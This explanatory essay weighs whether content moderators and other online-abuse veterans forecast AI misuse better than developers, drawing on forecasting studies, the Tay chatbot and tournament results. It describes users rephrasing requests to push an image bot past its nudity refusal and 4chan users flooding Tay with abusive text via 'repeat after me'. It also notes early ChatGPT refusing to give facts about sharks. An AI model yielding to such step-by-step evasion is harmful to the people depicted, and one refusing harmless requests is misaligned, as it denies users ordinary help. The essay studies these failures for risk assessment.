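# Can content moderators and online community veterans forecast AI deployment failures?

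## What it means to forecast an AI deployment failure

An AI deployment failure is harm or public breakdown that follows the release of an AI product. Sometimes the product itself goes wrong, but often people misuse it, deliberately using it to harm, deceive or disrupt in ways its maker did not intend. Companies try to foresee such failures before release, and the engineers who built the product are the easiest people to consult. "Community veterans" may know more about what the public will do with it. The term here means people with long first-hand experience of online abuse, including content moderators, trust and safety staff (who write and enforce a platform's rules and investigate abuse), and people who once made trouble online themselves. Whether community veterans anticipate misuse better than developers do depends a good deal on what counts as anticipating.

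Suppose a social network adds an image-editing bot. Any user can reply to any photograph with the bot's name and an instruction, and the altered picture appears in the same public thread. The developers have checked that the bot refuses requests for nudity and gore. A woman who has moderated a large gaming forum for eight years reads the announcement and expects that within days users will use the bot on photographs of women they dislike. She expects that when it refuses to undress somebody, they will ask for a swimsuit, then for a wet shirt, and will compare results because the thread gives them an audience. A developer on the project expects a few embarrassing pictures and a quick fix.

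If the moderator turns out to be right, that alone does not show that moderators forecast well. She may have made twenty such predictions that month, and she never said how likely any of them was.

### What each kind of veteran sees

Paid frontline moderators see a large volume of posts that users have reported or filters have caught, so they learn what abuse looks like after it has appeared and been detected. They rarely learn what the poster did next, and they have little reason to know what the product team plans to release. Platforms usually place this work in operations teams, which also manage outside vendors and handle crises. *Key Functions and Roles*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), describes those teams as "predicting problem areas", but it doesn't measure how well they do this.

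A volunteer moderator who runs a forum on Reddit or a server on Discord sees fewer posts than a company's central moderators but knows the people. She recognises returning troublemakers, running jokes and old feuds. She doesn't see what happens outside her own community, and she misses things within it. *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023), an interview study of Reddit moderators dealing with AI-generated content, takes its title from a moderator's remark. Social media companies now employ fewer central moderators and rely more on volunteers, according to *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026), so this group matters more than it did.

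Policy staff write the rules and argue over the cases that do not fit them. Investigators trace accounts that act together, so they see organised abuse that looks harmless when each post is read alone. Some of these people also review the content directly. In CJR's *Black in Moderation*, a former senior policy expert at Twitter and Twitch describes starting a Monday in 2021 with a review of anti-Black hate speech. Policy staff are more likely than moderators to hear of a launch in advance, but what they know about ordinary users comes mostly from unusual cases.

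Former trolls know from experience what motivates trolling, what gets a reaction, and what to try when the obvious approach is blocked. But they have no good way to tell how typical they were, and their knowledge goes out of date along with the platforms where they learned it.

Unlike these people, developers know what the bot's filter blocks, how many users will get access on the first day, and whether anyone can switch the feature off. The moderator's prediction about swimsuits depends on both human nature and a filter she has never seen.

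### Four tasks under one name

People use "forecasting" for at least four different tasks, and each has its own way of keeping score.

The simplest type of forecast is to name a failure that could happen, without saying how likely it is. Most of what trust-and-safety specialists have published about AI is of this type. Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders*, brought together 43 specialists in child safety, elections, harassment, scams and violent extremism for day-long workshops between March 2024 and January 2025. The participants filled in 99 cards describing changes they thought could come within one or two years. They described scammers overseeing dashboards of chatbots and teenagers using apps that turn ordinary photographs into nudes. The researchers did not ask them for probabilities.

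We can score a list like this by its precision, the share of predicted failures that occur, and its recall, the share of actual failures that it predicted. Suppose the moderator lists 20 misuses of the image bot, 6 of them happen, and 8 distinct misuses happen in all. Her precision is 6/20, or 30%, and her recall is 6/8, or 75%. She can raise recall by listing more misuses, though this usually lowers precision. She can also raise both by being vague, which is the harder problem in practice. For example, *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) quotes a risk that one developer recorded for a text-to-video model, "outputs realistic faces", which nearly any deepfake scandal would confirm.

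Ranking means deciding which failures deserve attention first. Software can help with part of this. *RiskLens* (2026) uses a new product's features to rank past incidents by their relevance to it. One can score a ranking by counting how many of the predicted top five are in the actual top five, or by computing a rank correlation, which runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect match.

The data that Rao and colleagues collected show how far a good ranking can sit from a good sense of size. They took 37,401 mentions of risk from the documentation that developers attach to models on Hugging Face, a public repository, and compared them with 869 recorded incidents. For the five categories most common among the incidents, the shares were:

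| Category | Share of developers' risk mentions | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 27% |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

The two rankings differ by a single swap, which gives a rank correlation of 0.9, but malicious use is more than five times as common among the incidents as among the developers' mentions. The developers were not asked to make forecasts. How often they write about a risk is a poor measure of how likely they think it is, and many of them had copied the text from other models' documentation. The incident database depends on press coverage and includes cases years older than the documentation, which runs only to July 2024.

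A probability forecast is stricter. It states a chance that a precisely defined event happens by a given date: for instance, a 30% chance that by 31 March a national newspaper reports that the bot made a sexualised image of an identifiable person without consent. The standard measure is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities *p* and the outcomes *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

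Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

A lower Brier score is better. If someone gives three events probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 and only the first happens, the squared gaps between the forecasts and the outcomes (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01. The score is their mean, 0.047. Someone who said 0.5 each time would score 0.25.

Calibration is a related but weaker virtue. A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which she gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. She can achieve that without any insight into particular cases by quoting the base rate, which is how often events of this kind have happened in comparable cases. Quoting the base rate scores especially well when events are rare. If 2 of 100 conceivable misuses occur, a person who says 2% for every one gets a Brier score of about 0.02, which looks excellent but doesn't help the product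 team work out which two to prevent. Brier scores therefore allow a fair comparison only between people who answered the same questions, and only if there were many questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites an estimate that in a 50-question tournament, a forecaster whose judgments contain substantial noise would still beat a perfect one 24% of the time.

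Many published probabilities about AI are hard to score. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 AI experts rated 24 risks over three anonymous rounds, reading one another's reasons between rounds. This is a form of expert elicitation, a structured way to collect and combine specialists' numerical judgments. The panel gave "dangerous capabilities" a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. But the definition of catastrophe includes a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, and civilisation-scale damage to, for example, democratic norms, and two honest judges in 2030 could disagree about whether that last kind of damage had happened. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe and don't claim that they match real-world frequencies.

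The last part of a forecast is when the failure will happen and how large it will get. One can score a predicted date by its error in weeks, and a predicted range by whether it contains the true number, with more credit for narrower ranges. The true number is usually hard to get. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) analysed 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 and found no regulator that counts incidents per unit of deployment. Lacking a better measure, the paper estimated people's exposure to the technology from the popularity of eight software projects on GitHub. A moderator who correctly predicted "a flood" of abusive edits might therefore be unable to show it.

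Skill at one of these tasks does not guarantee skill at the next. Suppose the moderator gives every item on her list of 20 a 90% chance, and only six happen. Her Brier score is 0.57, more than twice as bad as the 0.25 she would have scored by saying 50% throughout. A cautious generalist would never have thought of the wet shirt, and he may know nothing about forums except that about a third of such warnings come true. But if he gives every item on the same list a 30% chance, he scores 0.21.

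### Tacit knowledge, red teaming and risk assessment

A moderator may not be able to list everything she knows. Some of it may be tacit knowledge, which is know-how that a person uses reliably but cannot fully put into words. The idea comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose starting point, quoted in Smith's *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* (2003), was that "we can know more than we can tell". A moderator may sense that a thread is about to turn nasty well before she can point to the post that made her think so. One specialist in the workshops that Kelley and colleagues ran valued easy moderation cases for this reason, as a way for a team to train itself and settle its norms, and worried that automation would take them away. Simply asking moderators for predictions probably misses some of this knowledge, so methods for drawing it out matter. Feeling certain about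 a judgment also doesn't prove that it is accurate. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009) that an intuition deserves trust only to the extent that the environment is predictable and the person has had the chance to learn its regularities.

Red teaming is a more active way to find failures. Testers act as hostile or careless users, before or after release, and try to make the system do what it should not. A child-safety specialist told Kelley and colleagues that the work meant thinking like a bad actor and then seeing the model produce what was asked for. A red team that gets the image bot to produce a degrading picture has shown that the failure is possible, rather than just naming it. The test doesn't establish how many users will bother to do the same, or how soon.

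Both kinds of finding should inform pre-release risk assessment, in which the developer identifies the harms a product could cause, estimates their likelihood and severity, and decides whether to release, change or hold it. Law and policy increasingly expect this from makers of the most advanced models. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point to the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and companies' commitments at the Seoul summit, and observe that all three leave the method largely undefined. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" methods, but specialists do not agree on what those are. Jackson and colleagues are mainly concerned with catastrophic misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Companies have even less guidance for assessing the less severe harms of an image bot.

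### Three answers, and a missing study

One view is that community veterans see misuse first, because misuse depends more on people than on models. Rao and colleagues offer some support for this, suggesting that developers and researchers both underrate malicious use because it depends on unpredictable human behaviour. *ECHO* (2025) makes the related point that laypeople may notice everyday consequences that expert assessments overlook.

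Others hold that forecasting is a separate skill that subject knowledge does not confer. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes even subject-matter experts as "often poor forecasters in their area of expertise". The people who do best are superforecasters, generalists selected for a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026) recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified them through tournaments. They also have blind spots, and underestimated progress on AI benchmarks in an experiment that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes.

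Companies may also be ignoring foresight that already exists. Several of the specialists in the study by Kelley and colleagues complained of thin resources, and one said that money was going to the next ten years of AI instead of today's problems. They have an interest in saying so, but they may still be right. Ignored warnings can at least be scored. If the image bot's makers heed the moderator and close the swimsuit loophole, the abuse never happens and her forecast counts as a miss. To score her fairly, the forecasting question has to be conditional on the product being released as designed.

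The three views are compatible. Veterans could be the best at naming failures, mediocre at giving probabilities, and still neglected by companies.

A direct test would ask moderators and developers the same dated questions about the same products and score both groups' answers. No such study appears to exist. The comparison by Rao and colleagues covers developers but not moderators, as does *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), which compares the safety concerns of people who build software on top of AI models with 874 recorded incidents.

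*A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a contest between groups of forecasters. It describes four workshops, held in the winter of 2021–22, about an imaginary phone keyboard that warns users when a message looks toxic. The eighteen participants were split into four groups: early-career researchers in human-computer interaction, experts on online hate and bullying, volunteer moderators, and people who had sent toxic messages and regretted it. All four groups foresaw that users would evade the detector and that some would compete for the highest toxicity score. The moderators and the former senders added that an abuser might take a high score as confirmation that the insult was a good one. Only the moderators raised the possibility that hostile communities would submit false corrections to the system.

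The moderators named every kind of abuse that Warner and colleagues describe, and the researchers and experts named half. This suggests that moderators may be better at naming kinds of abuse, but the evidence is weak. Each group had at most five members, the analysis was not designed for counting, and the researchers were not engineers defending their own product. Nobody released the keyboard, so there are no outcomes to check the lists against. A proper trial would need real launches, forecasters with equal access to the product's details, and well over 50 questions, because Brier scores are noisy.

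## The case that community veterans see misuse first

People who think community veterans see misuse first talk mostly about users and little about models. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot, and within hours users had it posting racist abuse. The game developer Zoë Quinn, a frequent target of online harassment, responded that designers who don't ask "how could this be used to hurt someone" have failed, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019). The day after the launch, the chatbot researcher Caroline Sinders made the argument at length in *Microsoft's Tay is an Example of Bad Design* (2016). She wrote that people test a machine's limits because breaking things is fun, and that Twitter had a history of harassment, especially of women. She thought that if users could teach the bot to be racist,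 that was a design flaw and Microsoft's fault.

In its strongest form, the argument is that developers know what is new about a product, but misuse depends mainly on people, their reasons, and methods they have already practised elsewhere. A veteran who recognises the situation can therefore foresee misuse without understanding the model better than its makers do.

### Where the advantage would come from

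Abusers reuse tactics that have worked before. Gamergate, the harassment campaign against women in video games that began in 2014, relied on brigading, in which a group attacks one person together. Its tactics are all still around, according to NPR's *How Gamergate Became A Template For Malicious Action Online*, which draws on the media scholar Whitney Phillips. A moderator who has dealt with brigading can expect a group to choose one woman and flood the image bot with her photographs, even if the moderator knows nothing about image models. Dhamani and Engler make a similar argument about disinformation in *How Generative AI Makes Content Moderation Both Harder and Easier*. They argue that generative AI gives attackers new capabilities but doesn't change the basic mechanics, so platforms will face much the same actors and behaviour as before. They also expect motivated people to use it in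 "novel and unexpected ways", and experience with past cases is little help in predicting those.

Software can supply some of these precedents. *RiskLens* describes Farsight, which shows developers reports of past incidents related to the prompt they are writing, and BLIP, which collects the undesirable consequences of technologies from online articles and sorts them. These tools give a developer more published precedents than any moderator could remember. Moderators still have the advantage of knowing about thousands of small episodes that no newspaper covered.

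Community veterans may also have a better idea of who will bother to misuse a system. Newton's *How Gamergate's earliest target came to empathize with her abusers* reports that Quinn, speaking at a festival in September 2015, admitted to having once been a "useful jerk" who insulted people online to bond with friends. Nearly all of Quinn's abusers seemed to think they were heroes taking on somebody powerful. Quinn had also asked 300 self-described former trolls why they stopped, and they usually answered that someone they respected had told them it wasn't cool. Those 300 had all stopped and were willing to talk about it, so they may not resemble the people who carry on.

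Different motives suggest different ways people will misuse the image bot. Somebody amusing himself will probably leave when he gets bored. Somebody performing for friends needs the public thread, so making the pictures private might deter him. A person with a grievance has already chosen a target and will keep rephrasing the request. Fraudsters don't need an audience, and they are common. Rao and colleagues classified 15% of recorded AI incidents as fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Most of these expectations are conjectures, but they are specific enough to test, and a developer who thinks only of "bad actors" would not arrive at them.

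Trust and safety staff also learn to ask what a feature permits, whatever its purpose. A report button is meant for flagging abuse, but forty people can also use it to try to get one person suspended. Shulruff and Menking (2026), in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, quote a definition of the field as the study of how people abuse the internet, "often using products the way they are designed to work". They interviewed 47 trust and safety professionals, nearly three-quarters of whom had at least ten years' experience. Some said their colleagues' varied backgrounds helped them imagine how a wide range of scenarios might play out. However, they were describing their own profession's skill, and one of them said that "you certainly could not foresee everything".

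### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that wrote in the style of a teenage girl, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Its engineers had trained it on anonymised public data and material by professional comedians, and they planned for it to learn more language from the people who talked to it. On launch day, one of the developers told BuzzFeed that more conversation would help Tay speak in a way that was "more appropriate and more relevant" (Reason, 2016). This forecast of Tay's behaviour, which may be the only one on record from before the failure, was wrong.

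A few hours after the launch, somebody posted a link to Tay's account on 4chan, a message board popular with trolls, and urged readers to flood the bot with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic language. IEEE Spectrum describes two ways such language could get into Tay's tweets. Any user could dictate a tweet with the "repeat after me" function, and Tay also absorbed some of what people said and later used it unprompted. When one user innocently asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism". It called the Holocaust "made up" and insulted Quinn by name, according to Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016). Tay posted more than 95,000 tweets in 16 hours before Microsoft took it offline.

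The volume of tweets mattered as well as the malice. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who ran a painting bot on Twitter, told Popular Science in *Here's How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot* that this sort of behaviour happens "even if only 0.05% of the time". At that rate, 95,000 tweets would include about 48 offensive ones, enough to cause a scandal, but a tester who read 200 replies would have a 90% chance of seeing none. Moderators deal with that small fraction every day, while developers who test typical conversations may never see it.

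Microsoft blamed a "coordinated effort" by users. Reason doubted that the users had needed to coordinate, though the 4chan post supports Microsoft's account. In an apology on 25 March, Microsoft said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this specific attack. Tay showed some sign of this preparation. Sinders noticed that it had special responses about Eric Garner, a Black man whom New York police killed in 2014, but none about rape, domestic violence or Gamergate. Tay's makers had thought about political controversy but apparently not about harassment, which is roughly what one would expect if community veterans see misuse first.

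Microsoft also had a misleading precedent. The Hustle's *Why, though?* reports Microsoft's claim that about 40 million people had talked to its earlier Chinese chatbot, Xiaoice, without incident. But Xiaoice's team had screened out objectionable material, according to Model View Culture's *Artificial Intelligence and the Virtual/IRL Divide*. Somebody who knew Twitter well would have asked whether a screened bot in China was a fair comparison.

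Many of the people who explained Tay's failure best were developers. Two days after the launch, the journalist Sarah Jeong published interviews with people who made Twitter bots as a hobby or as art. Darius Kazemi told her that most of his bots didn't interact with people directly and that he took care to make them seem inhuman (quoted in Rosenberg, 2016, *What does it mean to build bots ethically?*). Rob Dubbin had put a filter on his chatbot, Olivia Taters, but found that it came up with things the filter missed, and he deleted offensive tweets by hand (Boing Boing, 2016). Sinders worked on chatbots too. These people had experience running a bot among strangers on Twitter, which Tay's team seems to have lacked. People can get that experience without moderating a forum, so Tay is weaker evidence for moderators in particular than it first appears.

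It is also unclear whether anyone foresaw this failure. Sinders, Quinn and the botmakers all spoke after Tay had gone wrong, and there is no known earlier warning from any of them. They may not have heard of the bot in time to give one. Quinn gave a festival talk on the motives of abusers six months before the launch, but it had nothing to do with AI. The botmakers' precautions are better evidence, because Dubbin was already filtering and deleting, and people can revise their opinions after a scandal more easily than their habits. Still, a precaution shows only that someone thought a failure likely enough to guard against.

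Even the proposed remedies look easier in hindsight. Parker Higgins, another botmaker, told Jeong that stopping a bot from using slurs took one more line of code. But a bot can deny the Holocaust without using a slur, and Kazemi's own word filter was so broad that it also blocked "Pakistan".

### Veterans who moved into AI

Some trust and safety staff later went to work on AI, and their arguments do not depend on Tay. Willner (2024) had worked in the field for about 16 years when he gave his talk *Moderating AI and Moderating with AI* that March. He had been one of Facebook's original moderators, helped write its earliest content policies, and run trust and safety at OpenAI.

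He argued that controlling a chatbot has a lot in common with content moderation. Developers train a model to imitate examples of good behaviour, and they filter what users type and what the model returns. Both steps depend on sorting content by a rule, which moderators have always found hard. When ChatGPT launched, it wouldn't give people facts about sharks, because its makers had trained it to avoid violence and it applied that training too broadly. Facebook had a similar problem when it first outsourced nudity moderation to India. Moderators told to remove sexually explicit material took down photographs of people kissing and holding hands.

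On misuse, he said that "content is content", because people have uploaded so many pictures over the years that a model will rarely produce a kind that is new to social media. He said that AI companies had recognised this and hired trust and safety staff from social media. He also thought that regulators were paying too much attention to distant dangers and too little to image models that could already generate child sexual abuse material. He made an exception to "content is content" for red teaming, because social media users also evade filters but don't spend a long conversation trying to persuade or bully them into giving way.

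Willner did not claim that veterans forecast well, and some of what he said is evidence against it. When Facebook asked 12 full-time staff with a year's experience to classify child sexual abuse material independently, they agreed only about 40% of the time. He compared writing moderation policy to astrology, because the writers had to guess how moderators would react to their wording and could rarely test the guess. If policy staff struggle to predict their own moderators, they may not do much better with strangers. He also put the average stay in Airbnb's outsourced trust and safety teams at about nine months, so many moderators leave long before they become veterans.

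Luca Belli, who co-founded Twitter's team for machine-learning ethics in 2017, has more experience with companies than with trolls. His *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026) argues that chatbot makers are repeating what social networks did by running their own safety tests, choosing the methods, and asking everyone else to trust them. He notes that Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising in 2021, Twitter ended academics' free access to its data in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for monitoring Facebook and Instagram, in 2024. He concludes that outside scrutiny of AI needs legal backing, since companies can withdraw voluntary access whenever they like. This is carry-over again, applied to companies. It could help predict which safeguards a company will drop, but a forum moderator would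 have no special insight into that.

Belli also notes that outsiders can study a social network by collecting what it shows people, but only the user and the company can see a chatbot conversation. This limits what moderators can contribute. Tay posted in public, as the image bot would, so a moderator's knowledge of audiences and pile-ons applies to both. But someone who spends weeks getting a private chatbot to help him stalk a former girlfriend has no audience, and he may never have belonged to a community where a moderator could have watched him.

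### What developers overlook, and why

The case also assumes that developers are bad at anticipating misuse. Interview studies find gaps in what developers consider, but those gaps have several possible causes.

For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer science researchers at ten North American universities. Nine worked mainly in AI or related areas, and nine had released systems as public products or parts of them. They generally agreed that researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, but rarely did so themselves, because they had no formal method for it and academia rewarded fast progress and publication. The interviews are good evidence of how rarely these researchers try to anticipate consequences, but not of how well they would do it if asked. When Warner and colleagues did ask a group of researchers about the toxicity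 keyboard, the researchers came up with half the kinds of abuse that the moderators did.

Broader-impact statements could be better evidence of foresight, because researchers write them before anyone knows how their work will turn out. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required a statement in every submission for a time, then replaced it with a checklist. In the analyses that Do and colleagues cite, researchers used the statements to suggest how to write better ones. To test foresight, somebody would have to compare the early statements with what people later did with the research.

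The most direct recent evidence comes from *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026), which reports interviews with 35 IBM developers of AI agents, systems that use tools and take actions with some independence. Ten developers raised attacks on the tools and data that an agent can reach, and one had found in testing that an intruder could take over the whole system his team's agent ran on. These are attacks on the product, however, and the interviewers sorted the developers' concerns into ten risks, none of which is a customer using a working agent to harm somebody else.

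That omission may reflect sound judgment. More than half of the 35 worked on agents for customer support, information technology or corporate services, where few customers are likely to use the agent to harm a stranger. All of them had worked on reducing risks, so they were probably more alert to them than the average developer. They set some risks aside because they gave priority to whatever threatened performance, adoption or compliance, and 15 described risks as partly outside their control or responsibility. "I'm the tech guy," one said. Another put off dealing with the danger that an agent might exploit users' trust because it belonged later on the product's road map. He had already thought of the danger and ranked it low, so a moderator's list of possible misuses would not have changed his decision.

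The gap that Rao and colleagues found in developers' documentation is ambiguous in the same way. Malicious use made up 22% of incidents, 17% of the risks in academic frameworks, and 4% of the risks developers documented. The academics were not moderators either, but they came much closer than the developers by thinking about AI risk in general. Many developers seem hardly to have tried. About 85% of the risk sections had no real content, mostly because the developer had left the template's default text in place. Malicious use's share of the risks developers documented did rise about fourfold between 2022 and 2024, which Rao and colleagues attribute to the spread of models that handle more than text. Perhaps developers start to write about misuse once a product makes it hard to ignore, in which case the veterans' advantage is mainly that they notice it sooner.

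### The warnings nobody kept

Tay is famous because it failed, and journalists looked for people who could explain the failure, not for people who had wrongly predicted disaster for a harmless chatbot. The Hustle calls Tay a mistake that most people could have seen coming "from miles away". If that is true, veterans had no special insight. But the failure may only seem obvious in hindsight, in which case the veterans' confident explanations may also rely partly on hindsight.

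Interpreting a warning requires knowing how often the same people warn about launches that go well. Suppose one launch in ten ends in serious misuse, and veterans warn before 90% of those. If they also warn before 80% of the harmless launches, a warning raises the estimated chance of serious misuse only from 10% to about 11%. If they warn before 20% of the harmless launches, it raises the chance to 33%. The usefulness of a warning in this example depends entirely on how often veterans warn before harmless launches, and Tay can at best add one case to the 90% figure.

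Nobody has measured that second figure. Many of the professionals whom Shulruff and Menking interviewed said that their companies saw them as a cost, or as naysayers who block new products. Product teams have reasons to resent objections, so the reputation may be undeserved. But if a team hears an objection before every launch, it can't tell which launch to worry about. Some warnings are also too vague to score. Champandard, for example, expected most reply bots to remain vulnerable to politically motivated attacks, but he gave no date and didn't define an attack.

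Selection bias also affects the developers' record, because when they foresee a misuse and block it, there is usually no incident for a database to record and no article to cite. Tay's special responses about Eric Garner are a rare exception, and Sinders mentioned them only while complaining that others were missing.

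## The case that forecasting is a separate skill

Nobody has counted how often community veterans warn about launches that go well, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock kept a similar count for political experts. Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) traces the work to the 1980s, when Tetlock noticed that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. They couldn't all be right, and it was impossible to tell from their credentials which of them were.

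People who think forecasting is a separate skill can accept that a moderator knows far more about trolls than a statistician does. They doubt that this knowledge tells her whether a particular kind of abuse has a 30% or a 70% chance of happening. A moderator can work for years without doing what is needed to get that number right: starting from the base rate, adjusting it by about the right amount when she learns something new, and checking afterwards how many of her 70% predictions came true.

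The moderator's knowledge may even make her forecasts worse, because adding detail to a story makes it more convincing but less likely. Her prediction about the image bot has four steps, from choosing victims to comparing results in the thread. If each step has an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four is only 41%. Someone who has watched the same thing happen on her own forum may find that absurdly low.

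### From political experts to superforecasters

Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports on more than 80,000 probability estimates, collected over roughly two decades from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. He typically offered three outcomes, such as a country's growth rate rising, falling or staying about the same, and asked for the chance of each. As a group, the experts did no better than someone who gave every outcome one chance in three, and they did worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. They were hardly more accurate within their specialties than outside them. They did beat Berkeley undergraduates who had read only short briefings, so knowledge helped, but the benefit seems to have levelled off at about what an attentive newspaper reader knows.

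In Tetlock's study, the experts' style of thinking mattered more than their credentials. Those who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds did better than those who fitted everything into one big theory. A veteran moderator who puts all online abuse down to boredom would probably have done badly, however experienced she was.

Tetlock next looked for people who forecast well. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, began a four-year forecasting tournament. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered it with the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers answered about 500 questions on world events. The researchers chose at random who would get training in probability and who would work in a team. The training took about an hour and improved accuracy by roughly 10% over a whole year, according to Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015).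 Teams also did better than people working alone.

Each year the project picked out its most accurate forecasters, roughly the top 2%, called them superforecasters, and had them work together. Some of the thousands of volunteers would have reached the top 2% by luck, but luck alone was unlikely to keep them there, and about 70% of superforecasters kept their place from one year to the next. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports that the superforecasters' combined forecasts had a Brier score of 0.146, compared with 0.195 for those of ordinary participants. It also notes that superforecasters are a tiny minority of people who chose to enter a tournament, and that tournament questions are much tidier than real decisions.

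This is good evidence that forecasting skill exists and that people can learn some of it, but it doesn't settle whether skilled forecasters beat experts. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, advertises that it was over 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified information. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022), distinguishes three claims, that good forecasters beat the public, that they beat simple models, and that they beat experts, and finds the third much less secure. In that comparison with analysts, the analysts' forecasts came from an internal prediction market, while the project used its best formula for combining individual estimates. When the project's volunteers also traded in a market, they did about as well as the analysts, so at least part of the 30% advantage came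 from the formula.

### Experts and superforecasters on the same questions

A more direct comparison began in June 2022, when 169 experts and superforecasters entered the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months they answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, explained their reasoning, and tried to persuade one another. The organisers paid for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. A post that Williams wrote with the organisers lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. One of them must be wrong, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the accuracy results.

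By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. If accuracy follows a bell curve, a typical member of the better group would beat about 57% of the worse group. A separate sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

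The superforecasters were chosen for forecasting accurately and the experts were not, yet the experts did as well on questions in their own fields. This suggests that expertise does add something. Knowing the subject seems to have been about as useful as a proven record of forecasting.

On AI the experts did better. The institute reported the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad:

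| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we treat these as four yes-or-no events, the experts' figures give a Brier score of about 0.58 and the superforecasters' about 0.82, against 0.25 for answering 50% every time. But the four errors should count as little more than one, because anyone who underestimated AI progress in 2022 would have made them all.

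The questions on green technology also make the experts' lead on AI look less like insight. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did on both subjects, but were closer only on AI, where change was fast. Moderators might have a similar bias, expecting more abuse than generalists do. They would then seem prescient about Tay, which users attacked, but too pessimistic about a chatbot that users left alone.

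Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, or another that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly, and such rules do well on both.

Combining forecasts helped much more than choosing the right kind of forecaster. Taking the median of the participants' answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to lift an average participant to roughly the 84th percentile. That is more than five times the largest gap between groups. The median works because some people guess too high and others too low, and a few extreme answers barely move it. But there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, and it didn't beat the trend. It also can't remove an error that everyone shares, so combining forecasts would not have corrected the AI predictions.

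Most of the gain in the tournament came from combining many answers. This suggests that a company assessing the image bot should focus first on asking several people separately, and then on whether they are moderators or superforecasters.

The experts were also an unusual group. Comments under Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* give dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. They also quote the full report's figure that about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about existential risk is common. The experts who stayed may have been more interested in forecasting than their colleagues, and perhaps better at it. Moderators whose company asks them for probabilities between shifts may not be as interested.

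Experts and superforecasters remained far apart on the long-run questions. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Four months of argument changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views when the risk of embarrassing feedback was remote. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. Most published warnings about AI misuse have no date, so the people who make them also avoid embarrassing feedback.

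### Forecasts of harm from AI

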